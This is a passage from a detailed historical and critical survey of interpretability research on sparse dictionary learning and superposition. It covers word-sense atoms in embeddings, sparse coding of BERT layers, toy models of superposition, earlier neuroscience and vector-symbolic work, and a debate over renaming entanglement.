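| Mu and colleagues, 2 clusters | 7.3 | 57.1 |
| Mu and colleagues, 5 clusters | 14.5 | 44.1 |
| Arora and colleagues, 2 clusters | 6.1 | 58.6 |
| Arora and colleagues, 4 clusters | 9.9 | 51.9 |
| Arora and colleagues, 5 clusters | 11.5 | 46.4 |

Atoms are competitive on this task but not clearly better. Their F-score and V-measure are both higher than those of Neelakantan and colleagues with four clusters, and those of Huang and colleagues with five. Compared with Mu and colleagues, the atoms have a higher F-score but a lower V-measure with both two and five clusters, although the paper's text mistakenly reverses this for two. On a test of word similarity in context, the atoms reached a correlation of 0.652 with human ratings, slightly below the 0.657 of Huang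 and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had to retrain on the corpus to get their sense vectors, whereas the atoms came from already trained embeddings.

Arora and colleagues also invented a test called the police lineup, based on Chang and colleagues' word intrusion test. College students described each of 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words with eight related words. For instance, they described one sense of "bat" as "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The program receives an ambiguous word and 20 senses, some belonging to that word and the rest to other words, and has to pick out the true ones. When it chose four senses, 65% of its choices were correct (precision), and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Random choices would score about 18% and 20%. Non-native English speakers did about as well as the program.

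The lineup doesn't isolate what the atoms contribute. The program uses atoms from the word and from its related forms, such as plurals and past tenses. To score a candidate sense, it adds the sense's similarity to an atom and its similarity to the word's own vector. Arora and colleagues included the word's vector because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to separate all the senses in WordNet. Some of the 65% may therefore come from ordinary word similarity, which needs no sparse coding.

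### Two meanings of "superposition"

Arora and colleagues call the weighted sum itself a superposition, whereas Elhage and colleagues (2022) use the word to mean "that there are more features than dimensions". Either can occur without the other. If all text were about one of 100 topics, a 300-dimensional embedding could give each topic its own perpendicular direction. The vector for "tie" would still be a sum of senses, but there would be no superposition in the 2022 meaning. A network that represented five features as five directions in a plane, and only ever activated one at a time, would have superposition in the 2022 meaning even though no vector would be a sum.

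The embeddings of Arora and colleagues seem to fit both meanings of superposition, with up to five atoms added together and about 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say that their kind of superposition can occur in word embeddings. The original version of their paper, from September 2022, traces the hypothesis to polysemantic neurons and doesn't mention the work on word senses, which they acknowledged in a later revision.

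*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by a co-author of the 2022 paper, distinguishes composition from superposition. Composition means describing something by adding independent features, such as "green" and "square". Superposition means storing more items than there are neurons, and retrieving them requires a nonlinear step. The two compete for space, because the more features a network has to combine freely, the fewer it can store. A limit of five active atoms out of 2,000 is the kind of restriction that leaves room for both.

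Word senses are an odd case of composition, however, because "tie" normally has only one of its meanings in a particular sentence, whereas a green square is green and square at the same time. According to Theorem 2, a weight of 0.25 on the match sense means that a quarter of the occurrences of "tie" have that sense. A coefficient in an activation vector instead describes how strongly a feature is present in one particular input, so it would be a mistake to read one kind of coefficient as the other, even though they look the same in the equation.

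The sums also arise for different reasons. In Theorem 2, they come from averaging. A word has one vector for all the contexts in which it occurs, and the average of several kinds of context is a weighted sum. This would happen whether there were 100 discourses or 2,000. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress many features into few dimensions and then recover them. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, which is tolerable only if the features are rarely active together. Their theory therefore predicts when superposition will occur, whereas Theorem 2 does not predict how many directions an embedding will hold.

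Embeddings also don't have to compute anything with the senses, so overlap between atoms causes few problems. In a network that computes with its features, overlap can create unwanted connections between unrelated ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such connections a central obstacle to understanding how a model works in general, rather than just on single examples.

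Sparse coding works the same way whether the sum came from averaging or from a network packing in extra features, so the difference matters more for credit than for the method. Because the merged words had known senses, Arora and colleagues convincingly showed that separate meanings add up within one vector. But nobody knew the true atoms. The evidence that embeddings consist of about 2,000 underlying components comes from the repeated runs and from how the results look. It is suggestive, but far from the "unambiguous" demonstration that Elhage and colleagues had found missing. Counting each word as a feature would not fill that gap, because any large vocabulary has more words than its embedding has dimensions (here 60,000 and 300), with no experiment needed to show it.

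The two kinds of superposition may both occur in a transformer, which also starts from one fixed vector per token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "die", which is an English verb and a German article, and suggest that an early layer may distinguish such readings. If so, the first vector would contain a mixture of the kind Theorem 2 describes, and later layers would use the context to pick out the right part. Checking this requires applying dictionary learning to the layers of a working network.

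## Dictionary learning on the activations of whole networks before 2022

In March 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the layers of BERT, a transformer that Google had released in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once, so each word's vector can depend on the words before and after it. Yun's co-authors included Olshausen and Yann LeCun, who had both worked on the earlier methods.

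Yun and colleagues wanted an alternative to probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a layer's vectors to predict, for example, each word's part of speech. If the classifier succeeds, the layer must contain that information. Yun's group thought that most probing tasks are too easy to show what a model can do, that a probe can only confirm structure researchers already had in mind, and that it is hard to tell where in the network the model learned something. Dictionary learning needs no labels, so it can find patterns that nobody was looking for.

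### One dictionary for all layers

The hypothesis, which extends the one about word embeddings, is that the vector for a word in context is a sparse sum of "transformer factors", the atoms of the dictionary. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the vector at any layer should contain contributions from all the layers below. Yun and colleagues therefore pooled the vectors from different layers and learned a single dictionary for all.

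Using one dictionary for all layers makes the layers comparable. With a separate dictionary for each layer, factor 30 in layer 2 would have no particular relation to factor 30 in layer 4. But a shared dictionary assumes that a feature keeps roughly the same direction across layers. BERT also normalises each vector after every addition, so the vectors are not exact sums of what the layers contributed.

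Yun and colleagues used the same objective that Zhang and colleagues had used for word embeddings, which is squared error plus an L1 penalty, with no negative coefficients. They set λ to 0.27 after trying values from 0.03 to 3. Because they halve the squared error, the penalty lowers an atom's coefficient by 0.27 when that atom has length one and is the only one active. This reduction is small compared with the strongest activations in the paper, which are around 9.

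Training alternates between computing the codes and updating the atoms, as in 1996. Each round draws 200 vectors from the pooled layers, computes their codes with 1,000 steps of FISTA (300 are usually enough), and then updates the atoms once.

The program ran 200,000 rounds in about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, processing 40 million vectors, counting repeats. Bricken and colleagues later used 200 times as many. The method has no encoder, so every new sentence needs its own search.

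Common words would dominate this training, because "the" supplies far more vectors than "soprano". To correct for this, Yun and colleagues used a weight of 1/√f for a word with frequency f when updating the atoms. The formula in their appendix puts the weights between the dictionary and the codes, where the matrix dimensions do not match. credwood, who had adapted the code for other transformers, gives an account that makes more sense in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, where the weights apply to each token's error. Squaring the error turns the weight into 1/f, so a word that occurs 10,000 times counts for 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in total, the same as a word that occurs 100 times. This fits the stated aim that all words should contribute equally.

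credwood also notes two things that the paper leaves out. In practice the code collects vectors from every other layer, and its "sentences" are stretches of text cut to a certain length, which often start and stop in the middle of a sentence.

### Where a factor appears

To find where in BERT a factor matters, Yun and colleagues gave it an importance score at each layer, which is the average of its 1,000 largest coefficients there. Factors whose scores peak in the early layers and then slowly decline mostly correspond to particular meanings of words. Factors whose scores rise slowly and peak in the upper layers correspond either to patterns within a sentence or to patterns that span a longer text. The scores of these last two groups change across layers in similar ways, so Yun and colleagues had to sort the factors by hand.

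The curves are fairly smooth. Yun and colleagues conclude that a feature from an early layer stays in the vector, with its weight gradually decreasing as more features are added. Any network that mostly adds to its vectors should show some of this smoothness. But when Yun and colleagues drew the same curves for the raw dimensions of the vectors, they found no clear pattern.

### Factor 30 and the word "left"

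The best-supported example is factor 30. At layer 0, presumably BERT's input embedding, the passages that activate it most strongly include mentions of a left hand, the left wing of a political party, a left halfback and a man who left his family in Italy. According to Yun and colleagues, most of the strongest passages at layer 2 are about leaving, and all of them are by layer 4.

They checked this with the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which people have labeled every word's part of speech. At layer 0, factor 30 was on average no more active for "left" as a verb than for its other uses. A difference appeared at layer 2, and at layer 4 the factor separated the verb from the other uses almost completely. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict whether "left" was a verb from factor 30's activation at layer 4 alone.

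| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron part-of-speech tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Factor 30 alone | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

It is striking that one number does this well, since factor 30 was learned without part-of-speech labels. But the lead of 0.2 points is tiny, and the other two systems have to label every word in a text, whereas this classifier handles one word and was fitted to labelled examples of it. The table therefore does not show that factor 30 is a better tagger. A classifier trained on the full layer-4 vector for "left", or on its best single dimension, would have been a more telling comparison.

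The label also doesn't match the test. Yun and colleagues describe the factor as "left" in the sense of "leaving, exiting", but the Brown corpus marks parts of speech, not senses. Their appendix suggests the factor responds to the verb more generally. Its fifteen sample passages for layer 4 include a man who left everything to his son, a story its author had left unfinished, and a government that left thousands unemployed.

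The results match Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that early layers sort out ambiguous tokens. Arora and colleagues' theory implies that the input vector for "left" is a mixture of its senses. If so, the verb's component should be present from the start in every context, and later layers should strengthen or weaken it, as happens with factor 30. A fuller test would also track the factors for the direction and the political wing, and check that they fade when "left" is a verb.

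Other word-level factors are less consistent. Factor 33 is supposed to represent "light" in the sense of what makes objects visible, yet one of its three examples in the main text is a "light-brown" Volkswagen. The preprint describes all the top words as having a single sense, while the published version changes this to "nearly all" and describes the Volkswagen as a rare exception. Exceptions are not very rare in Yun and colleagues' longer list of fifteen passages, which also has a light-industrial building, two mentions of a toy company called Early Light, and three cases of somebody appearing in a sympathetic or unflattering light.

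### Patterns within a sentence

For ten factors with late peaks, Yun and colleagues described each factor's pattern and counted how many of its 200 strongest activations in each of four layers fitted the description. The table shows six of the ten.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement converted in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Consecutive years naming a sports season | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
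| An institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| A person's name and career, introducing their opinion | 15.5% | 99% | 100% | 98.5% |
| A US place written as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
| Something unfortunate happening | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A probing study would probably have missed the factor for unit conversions, which responds to text like "56 inches (140 cm)". In layers 4 and 6 it responds to parts of the pattern, such as brackets and numbers, and from layer 8 it responds mainly to the complete pattern. This gradual build-up is visible because the same factor exists in every layer.

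A high percentage means that the description fits the factor's strongest activations, but the description may still be wrong. For example, all fifteen sample passages for one factor labelled "past tense" are in the past tense, so the label would score 100%. But in every passage, a critic, magazine, ratings board or company is ranking, describing or releasing something, as in "Rolling Stone ranked 'Imagine' number three". The label is far too broad, and counting how many top passages fit it cannot reveal this. One would also need to check whether other kinds of past-tense verbs activate the factor.

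The label "male name" does not fit all fifteen passages for that factor, which include the names of a mushroom species, *Mutinus elegans*, and a dinosaur, *Camarasaurus grandis*. Eight of the passages contain "Jr.", "Sr." or "the Elder", so the factor may respond to whatever follows the main part of a name.

The 200 activations are also not independent evidence, because many of the sample passages are overlapping excerpts from the same article. For example, six of the fifteen passages for "African names" mention the same man, Mwanga, in connection with the making of one album.

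### Changing the words

Yun and colleagues tested more directly what factor 35, which they named "consecutive adjectives", responds to. The passage that activated it most described an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They changed the wording of this passage and measured the factor's activation again at layer 8.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
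| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives, such as "heartbroken" and "boring" | 8.2 |
| A new sentence calling a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| First adjectives deleted, leaving "thrilling and sometimes downright silly" | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives: "natural, smooth, rock, electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by a marker for unknown words | 5.3 |
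| An unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

They take this as confirmation, since texts closer to the pattern activate the factor more. The new sentence about a book is the best evidence, because it shares hardly any words with the original. But the version with the four neutral adjectives scores lower than the version with the first adjectives deleted, and it should score higher if the factor simply detected runs of adjectives. Emotional or judgmental wording seems to matter more than the length of the list. The other top passages for this factor are also nearly all from reviews, so "a critic piling on praise or blame" might be a better name. Each condition has only one sentence, so neither reading is certain.

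Even so, this was a better test than reading the top passages, because the authors had to predict the activation for texts they wrote themselves, and those predictions could have been wrong.

### Patterns across a longer text

In the upper layers, a word's vector can reflect text that is dozens of words away, so knowing which word activates a factor does not explain why. Yun and colleagues used LIME, an existing method for explaining a model's output by changing its input. For one passage and one factor it works like this:

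1. Replace some randomly chosen tokens with a marker for unknown words.
2. Compute the factor's coefficient for the altered passage.
3. Repeat this many times with different tokens.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the coefficient from which tokens remained, giving more influence to versions close to the original.

The linear model has one weight per token, and a large positive weight means the factor drops when that token is missing. The authors ran the procedure twice, the second time with only the most influential tokens. They then coloured the text by weight and called the result a saliency map.

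Factor 322 responds to the beginning of a biography. Its maps highlight names, dates of birth, relatives and careers, each of which is itself a smaller pattern. The training text looks like Wikipedia, where biographies follow a fixed layout, and many of the top passages contain a heading such as "Early life". The factor may therefore partly reflect the layout.

Factor 297 is the most abstract. Yun and colleagues call it a "repetitive pattern detector" because a phrase or structure recurs in its top passages. In one, the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" appears twice, and another lists several kinds of airline passenger in nearly the same words. In some passages in the appendix, little more than a name or an engine's model number recurs. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects two nearly identical vectors "without caring what they are". This would be a remarkable finding, but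 LIME cannot establish it, because its linear model adds up a separate contribution from each token. It can show that both copies matter, but not that the match between them does. They could have tested this by replacing both copies with another repeated phrase, as they altered the adjectives for factor 35.

### What the experiments left out

All of these tests change or select the text and then observe the factor. Because none of them changes the factor and observes the effect on BERT, they are evidence about what activates a factor but not about what BERT uses it for. Such an intervention would have been possible, since BERT is trained largely to predict hidden words. One could remove factor 30 from the vector for "left" at layer 4 and check whether BERT's predictions for the surrounding words shift toward words that fit "left" as a direction.

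Yun and colleagues also did not put the reconstructed vectors back into BERT to measure how much worse its predictions became. They report neither the reconstruction error nor the average number of active factors, so readers cannot tell how much of BERT's activations the dictionary accounts for. The parts it misses could be the ones that affect BERT's predictions most.

Yun and colleagues also give no score over all factors or over a random sample of them. They mention the risk of "cherry-picking" and point readers to a website where they can browse the factors. That is more open than most papers of the time, but browsing doesn't show what share of the factors make sense. Without that figure, readers can't compare the dictionary with BERT's raw dimensions, which Yun and colleagues dismiss as not meaningful, or with a dictionary learned from a network with random weights.

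These omissions matter less for the paper's own claims than for later uses of it. In a ten-page workshop paper, Yun and colleagues offered a visualisation tool to supplement probing and concluded that the factors were "relatively reliable", which is about as much as their examples support.

### How many factors were there?

It is still unclear whether the dictionary has more factors (m) than dimensions (d). Yun and colleagues write that "typically m > d so that the representation is *overcomplete*", but Bricken and colleagues describe the result as an undercomplete basis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a later paper from the same company, similarly calls the method "non-overcomplete dictionary learning".

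BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, but the paper never gives m, the number of factors, even in the training appendix, which specifies λ, the batch size, the number of steps and the graphics card. "Typically" could describe sparse coding in general, so it doesn't establish that the dictionary used for BERT was overcomplete.

The factor numbers are only weak evidence of how many factors there were. The highest number the paper mentions is 386, which is consistent with either description. The total could be well above 400, because more than half of the factors discussed have numbers below 100, which suggests that the authors started at the beginning of the list rather than picking at random. The training time does not settle the question either, since a rough count of the arithmetic suggests that the graphics card could have trained several thousand factors in two days.

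Anthropic's two descriptions may be based on the released code or on contact with Yun and colleagues, but neither gives the dictionary's size. Both come from the same group, so the second is hardly independent confirmation of the first. The actual size has to come from the code or the trained dictionary. Until somebody reports it, it is safe to say only that Yun and colleagues presented an overcomplete method and did not state the size of the dictionary they trained.

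If a dictionary has 768 or fewer atoms, and none is a combination of the others, a vector has at most one exact code. This removes the ambiguity that led L1 minimisation to the wrong atoms for (1, 1) in the earlier example. But such a dictionary cannot reveal more than 768 features, even if the network represents more. An overcomplete dictionary can, but it brings back the ambiguity.

### Sparse codes for word senses in context

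Gábor Berend published *Sparsity Makes Sense* in November 2020, four months before the preprint by Yun and colleagues, who do not cite it. Berend had already computed sparse codes for contextual vectors from BERT, using more atoms than dimensions. The goal was word-sense disambiguation, which means deciding which of a word's senses applies in a given sentence, so Berend measured how strongly each atom was associated with each sense in WordNet.

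The measure of association was based on pointwise mutual information, the same quantity that Arora and colleagues had linked to word embeddings. Suppose an atom is active on 2% of all words but on 40% of the words that annotators marked with a certain sense. The atom is 20 times as common on those words as in the corpus overall, so its activity counts as strong evidence for that sense. For a new sentence, the program computes the word's code and chooses the sense whose associated atoms are most active.

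This method reached an F-score of 78.8 across five standard test sets, better than more complex systems designed for the task. Sparse codes also beat the dense vectors at part-of-speech tagging in four collections of annotated sentences. Berend tested thousands of words and senses, whereas Yun and colleagues examined the single word "left", so Berend's results give much more evidence about how well sparse codes separate meanings in general. But the method needs labelled senses, and it can score well without any single atom being interpretable, because many weak associations can add up to a correct answer. Berend also did not trace atoms from layer to layer, as Yun and colleagues did.

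### Networks for images

Researchers began decomposing the activations of image networks earlier. In a 2016 web essay, *Decoding the Thought Vector*, Gabriel Goh applied sparse coding to the hidden vectors with which a network summarises its input, such as a picture of a face. Goh proposed that each atom stands for a recognisable property. This is easy to examine in a network that generates images, because one can change how much of an atom is present and look at the new picture. Doing so is closer to an intervention than anything in the BERT paper, since the network turns the edited vector into an output. However, the essay was informal, relied on examples, and did not measure how many atoms were meaningful overall.

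A more common approach was non-negative matrix factorisation. An image network produces an activation vector for each position in a grid laid over the picture. If the rows of a matrix A are these vectors, the method looks for two smaller matrices, W and H, without negative entries, such that

A ≈ W H

Each row of H is an atom, a group of neurons that tend to be active together. The corresponding column of W shows how active that atom is at every position, so one can display it as a heat map over the image. The method does not penalise the coefficients as an L1 penalty would, but the atoms often correspond to separate parts of the image because they can only add to each other, never cancel out.

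Chris Olah and colleagues used this in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) to reduce the hundreds of neurons in a layer to a handful of groups, so that a person could take in an explanation at a glance. Each picture got its own groups. In the same year, Edo Collins, Radhakrishna Achanta and Sabine Süsstrunk factorised the activations for several pictures together in *Deep Feature Factorization*, so that the same atom could mark corresponding parts across them, such as the heads of different animals.

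These factorisations use far fewer atoms than the layer has neurons, because they are meant to summarise. They also don't depend on any view about how many features a network represents. A researcher has a reason to look for more atoms than neurons only once they suspect that the network represents more features than it has neurons.

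## The superposition hypothesis and its forerunners

That suspicion grew out of work on image networks. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert generated pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron, and found that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as animal faces and car bodies. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues traced the connections between neurons and found a car detector whose signal is spread in the next layer over several neurons, some of which seem to be dog detectors. They called this superposition. It could let a network use fewer neurons, and confusion would be rare because few pictures are dominated by both a dog and a car.

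Researchers had observed mixed neurons long before the 2020 essay. According to the 2024 forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, neuroscientists discussed them in the 1960s, and in the early 1980s Geoffrey Hinton considered what might cause them in artificial networks. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. The 2020 essay added an explanation but could not test it, because nobody knew the true features of an image network.

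### A network with known features

Elhage and colleagues got around this in 2022 by inventing the features. Each input x to their toy network is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

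h = W x

x′ = ReLU( Wᵀh + b )

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises

Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. This is roughly a sparse autoencoder turned inside out, because the network starts with the sparse code and compresses it.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features, gives them perpendicular directions and drops the rest, much like principal component analysis. Representing an extra feature would lower the error on that feature, but its overlap with the others would add at least as much error elsewhere. With the ReLU, the network does the same if the features are dense. As they become sparser, it starts to store extra features in overlapping directions.

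### Two features in one number

In the smallest case, two equally important features have to share a single number h. The network can keep the first and ignore the second, with W = (1, 0), or keep both with opposite signs, with W = (1, −1), which gives h = x₁ − x₂.

With the second option and no bias, an input with only the first feature active, such as x = (0.8, 0), gives h = 0.8 and Wᵀh = (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU sets the −0.8 to zero, so the output equals x. The output also equals x if only the second feature is active. But for x = (0.8, 0.6), h is 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features.

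Sharing therefore causes loss only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S, the expected loss is p²/3. If the model ignores the second feature and the bias b supplies the best constant guess for it, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4.

| Chance that a feature is active | Loss if the network ignores one feature | Loss if the features share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
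| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57%. Sharing is better for rarer features, and at 1% it is about 100 times better.

Elhage and colleagues compared formulas of this kind with trained networks over a range of sparsities and importances, training ten networks for each setting. The formulas and the networks both showed what they call a phase change, in which the network jumps from one arrangement to the other when their losses cross, rather than shifting gradually. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found a third arrangement for two features that are both dense and important, in which they have nearly the same direction and the network confuses them.

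### Pentagons and other shapes

With two dimensions for five features of varying importance, the network arranges the features differently depending on how sparse they are. If the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents the top four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five in a pentagon.

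In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with the value 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. The ReLU doesn't remove this error because it is positive. The network therefore learns a slightly negative bias, which cuts off small readings, and slightly longer vectors, which make up for what the bias subtracts from the true feature.

To study larger networks, Elhage and colleagues defined the share of a dimension that a feature gets:

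Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each in a regular pentagon has D = 2/5. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values of D clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. Each fraction corresponds to a geometric shape, such as a tetrahedron for 3/4 and a triangle for 2/3. Similar shapes solve the Thomson problem of placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly a quirk of the toy network.

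The results for correlated features may matter more in practice. If two features often occur together, the network tends to make them perpendicular. If it has too few dimensions for that, it puts them side by side, and with fewer still, it merges them into one direction, (a + b)/√2. The sparse coding objective can cause a similar merger by itself, but in the toy network the merger is already in the activations. A merged atom from a sparse autoencoder may therefore be a correct description of the network.

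Features that rarely occur together tend to end up in opposite directions. Which features share space therefore depends on the data, so networks trained on similar data should arrange their features in similar ways. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report something similar for large language models, where polysemantic structure transfers across architectures and training regimes.

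### Computing with overlapping features

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute with features as well as store them. They now allowed features to be negative and trained a network to output the absolute value of each one. Two neurons are enough for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned exactly this solution.

They then gave a network 100 features and only 40 neurons, which is enough for 20 features at two neurons each. On dense data, every neuron was dedicated to a single feature. When features were active 3% of the time, a few neurons mixed many of the less important features, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic. At levels in between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron would look monosemantic in its strongest activations, and only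 the weaker ones would reveal the mixture. This is a good reason to distrust labels based on top examples alone, such as those for the BERT factors.

In one of the learned mechanisms, a neuron receives feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −1/2, and passes its value to the respective outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If feature 2 is −1, the neuron's value is 0.5. The output for feature 2 is 1, as it should be, and the output for feature 1 is off by only 0.25. If feature 1 is 1, the neuron's value is 2. The output for feature 1 is correct, but the output for feature 2 is 4 instead of 0. A second neuron fixes this by strongly inhibiting output 2 whenever feature 1 is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

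From such results Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones.

### What the paper claimed

Elhage and colleagues concede that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and say it is closely related to compressed sensing and to neuroscientists' work on distributed codes. They describe their contribution as a direct demonstration that superposition occurs in a neural network "given a relatively natural setup", and a theory of when and why it occurs.

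The demonstration is convincing because the researchers made the features themselves and could count how many the network represented. The network didn't have to overlap them, since it could have dropped the extra features, as it did without the ReLU. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, independently replicated the main results. Redwood's researchers also found that the phase diagram is quite different with other activation functions, so the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously.

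It is debatable how natural the setup is, since the features are independent by default and each is a single direction by construction. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also questions the setup because training penalises the toy network for any positive interference, whereas real networks presumably learn to ignore small amounts. In support, the post points out that sparse autoencoders that round small values to zero outperform plain ones. This evidence is indirect at best, since it concerns the autoencoders rather than the networks they are used to study.

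Elhage and colleagues describe their toy results as only suggesting that superposition may also occur in real networks. Their evidence from real networks is that the theory fits several known facts. For example, the image network InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) argues that a complete list of a network's features would help to show that the network doesn't do certain harmful things. It considers training networks without superposition, using dictionary learning to find an overcomplete set of directions in an ordinary network afterwards, and combining the two approaches. Dictionary learning was expected to be a major engineering challenge, with a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. It was also unclear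 how to determine the number of features to look for.

### Sixteen coloured shapes

In *Local vs. Distributed Coding* (1989), the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared ways of storing many things in few neurons. Olah goes through Thorpe's examples in the 2023 note on composition and superposition, where the task is to represent four shapes in four colours with neurons that are either on or off.

| Thorpe's name | Neurons | How the code represents a green square |
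|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron for this combination |
| Semi-local | 8 | One neuron for green and one for square |
| Semi-distributed | Fewer than 8 | A pair of neurons for green and another pair for square |
| Highly distributed | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, like a four-digit binary number |

Olah argues that the codes in the table differ in two separate ways, composition and superposition, rather than along a single scale from local to distributed. The semi-local code needs fewer neurons because it uses composition, representing colour and shape separately. The highly distributed code needs fewer because it uses superposition, but it loses composition. If 1100 stands for a green square and 0011 for a red circle, both together give 1111, which stands for a third object, so the code works only if one object is present at a time. A later neuron also can't pick out most colours or shapes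 with a simple weighted sum. The semi-distributed code uses both composition and superposition, and most resembles the toy networks. It represents colour separately from shape, but overlaps the colours with each other and the shapes with each other, which is safe because an object has only one of each.

Thorpe had therefore already described codes that represent more items than there are neurons, and Elhage and colleagues cited the article from the start. They say that the neuroscience they had come across did not treat the chance of two features occurring together as central. In the toy networks, that chance determines whether superposition happens. Olah does not claim that the distinction between composition and superposition is new, and he asks readers to point him to earlier statements of it.

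### Vector symbolic architectures

Another group had been calculating with overlapping vectors since the 1990s. Vector symbolic architectures, or hyperdimensional computing, are models of how a brain or a computer could handle symbols as long vectors. The designer gives each symbol a random vector, for example one with 10,000 entries, each 1 or −1. Two such vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, so the space can hold far more symbols than it has dimensions.

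Adding vectors makes a set. The sum of the vectors for "red", "triangle" and "large" has a cosine of about 0.58 with each of the three and close to zero with every other symbol. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry ties them together, so one can write a scene as

red × triangle + blue × square

Multiplying the whole expression by "triangle" gives the triangle's colour. Each entry of "triangle" multiplied by itself is 1, so the first term becomes "red", and the second becomes a vector that resembles no symbol. Elhage and colleagues leave this problem aside. Their account would treat the scene as "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" all being present, without recording which colour goes with which shape.

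In a review of vector symbolic architectures, Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) call "computing in superposition" the field's distinguishing feature. A year later, Elhage and colleagues titled a section "Computation in Superposition". Olshausen, a co-author of the review, had also co-written *Superposition of many models into one* (2019), a paper on storing several whole models in one set of weights. Elhage and colleagues cited that paper in their first version, but added a note on vector symbolic architectures only after readers pointed out the connection. According to the same note, mathematicians already had a name, the "Mercedes-Benz frame", for the triangle that some toy networks form.

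The older models show that a system can be designed to store and process more items than it has dimensions. The toy networks added the finding that ordinary training will produce such a system from a network that could have done something else, and that this depends on sparsity.

### The charge of renaming

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, argued that the AI safety community was giving new names to old problems. One example was "polysemanticity" and "superposition", which machine-learning researchers already called "entanglement". The literature on disentanglement goes back to *Representation Learning*, the 2012 review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who wanted representations that separate the factors behind the data. Researchers typically trained networks to generate pictures and tried to make each dimension control one factor, such as an object's rotation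 or the lighting.

Casper thought the new vocabulary had split researchers into two groups who didn't read each other's work. Newcomers on the safety side learned about only one of the two literatures, and Casper admitted to having been confused by the terms. Casper criticized *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* both for missing citations and for starting a line of research that duplicated existing work. In Casper's view, disentanglement researchers had already produced useful methods for building networks that are easier to interpret.

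Casper also had a wider complaint about the safety community's habits, having often heard people there advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. In an interpretability survey Casper co-wrote, only 4 of 21 subsections drew significantly on the safety community's work.

### The replies

One commenter defended reframing in general, arguing that people don't see everything that follows from what they already know, so a new description of an old problem can be a shortcut, and that working something out again also teaches the method. Casper agreed that reframing can help but saw no benefit here. The defence is hard to refute because it is so general, but for that reason it is also little help in judging whether these particular terms were worth introducing.

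A second commenter argued that two groups often work on one topic under different names, and that their slightly different perspectives can be an advantage. To show real harm, the commenter said, Casper would have to name an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as Anthropic's and ran very similar experiments. Casper's reply conceded some of this but named no such paper. In the same discussion, the researchers behind another technique, causal scrubbing, admitted that they had forgotten to cite a closely related line of work they knew well. This supports the complaint about citation habits, but not the one about superposition.

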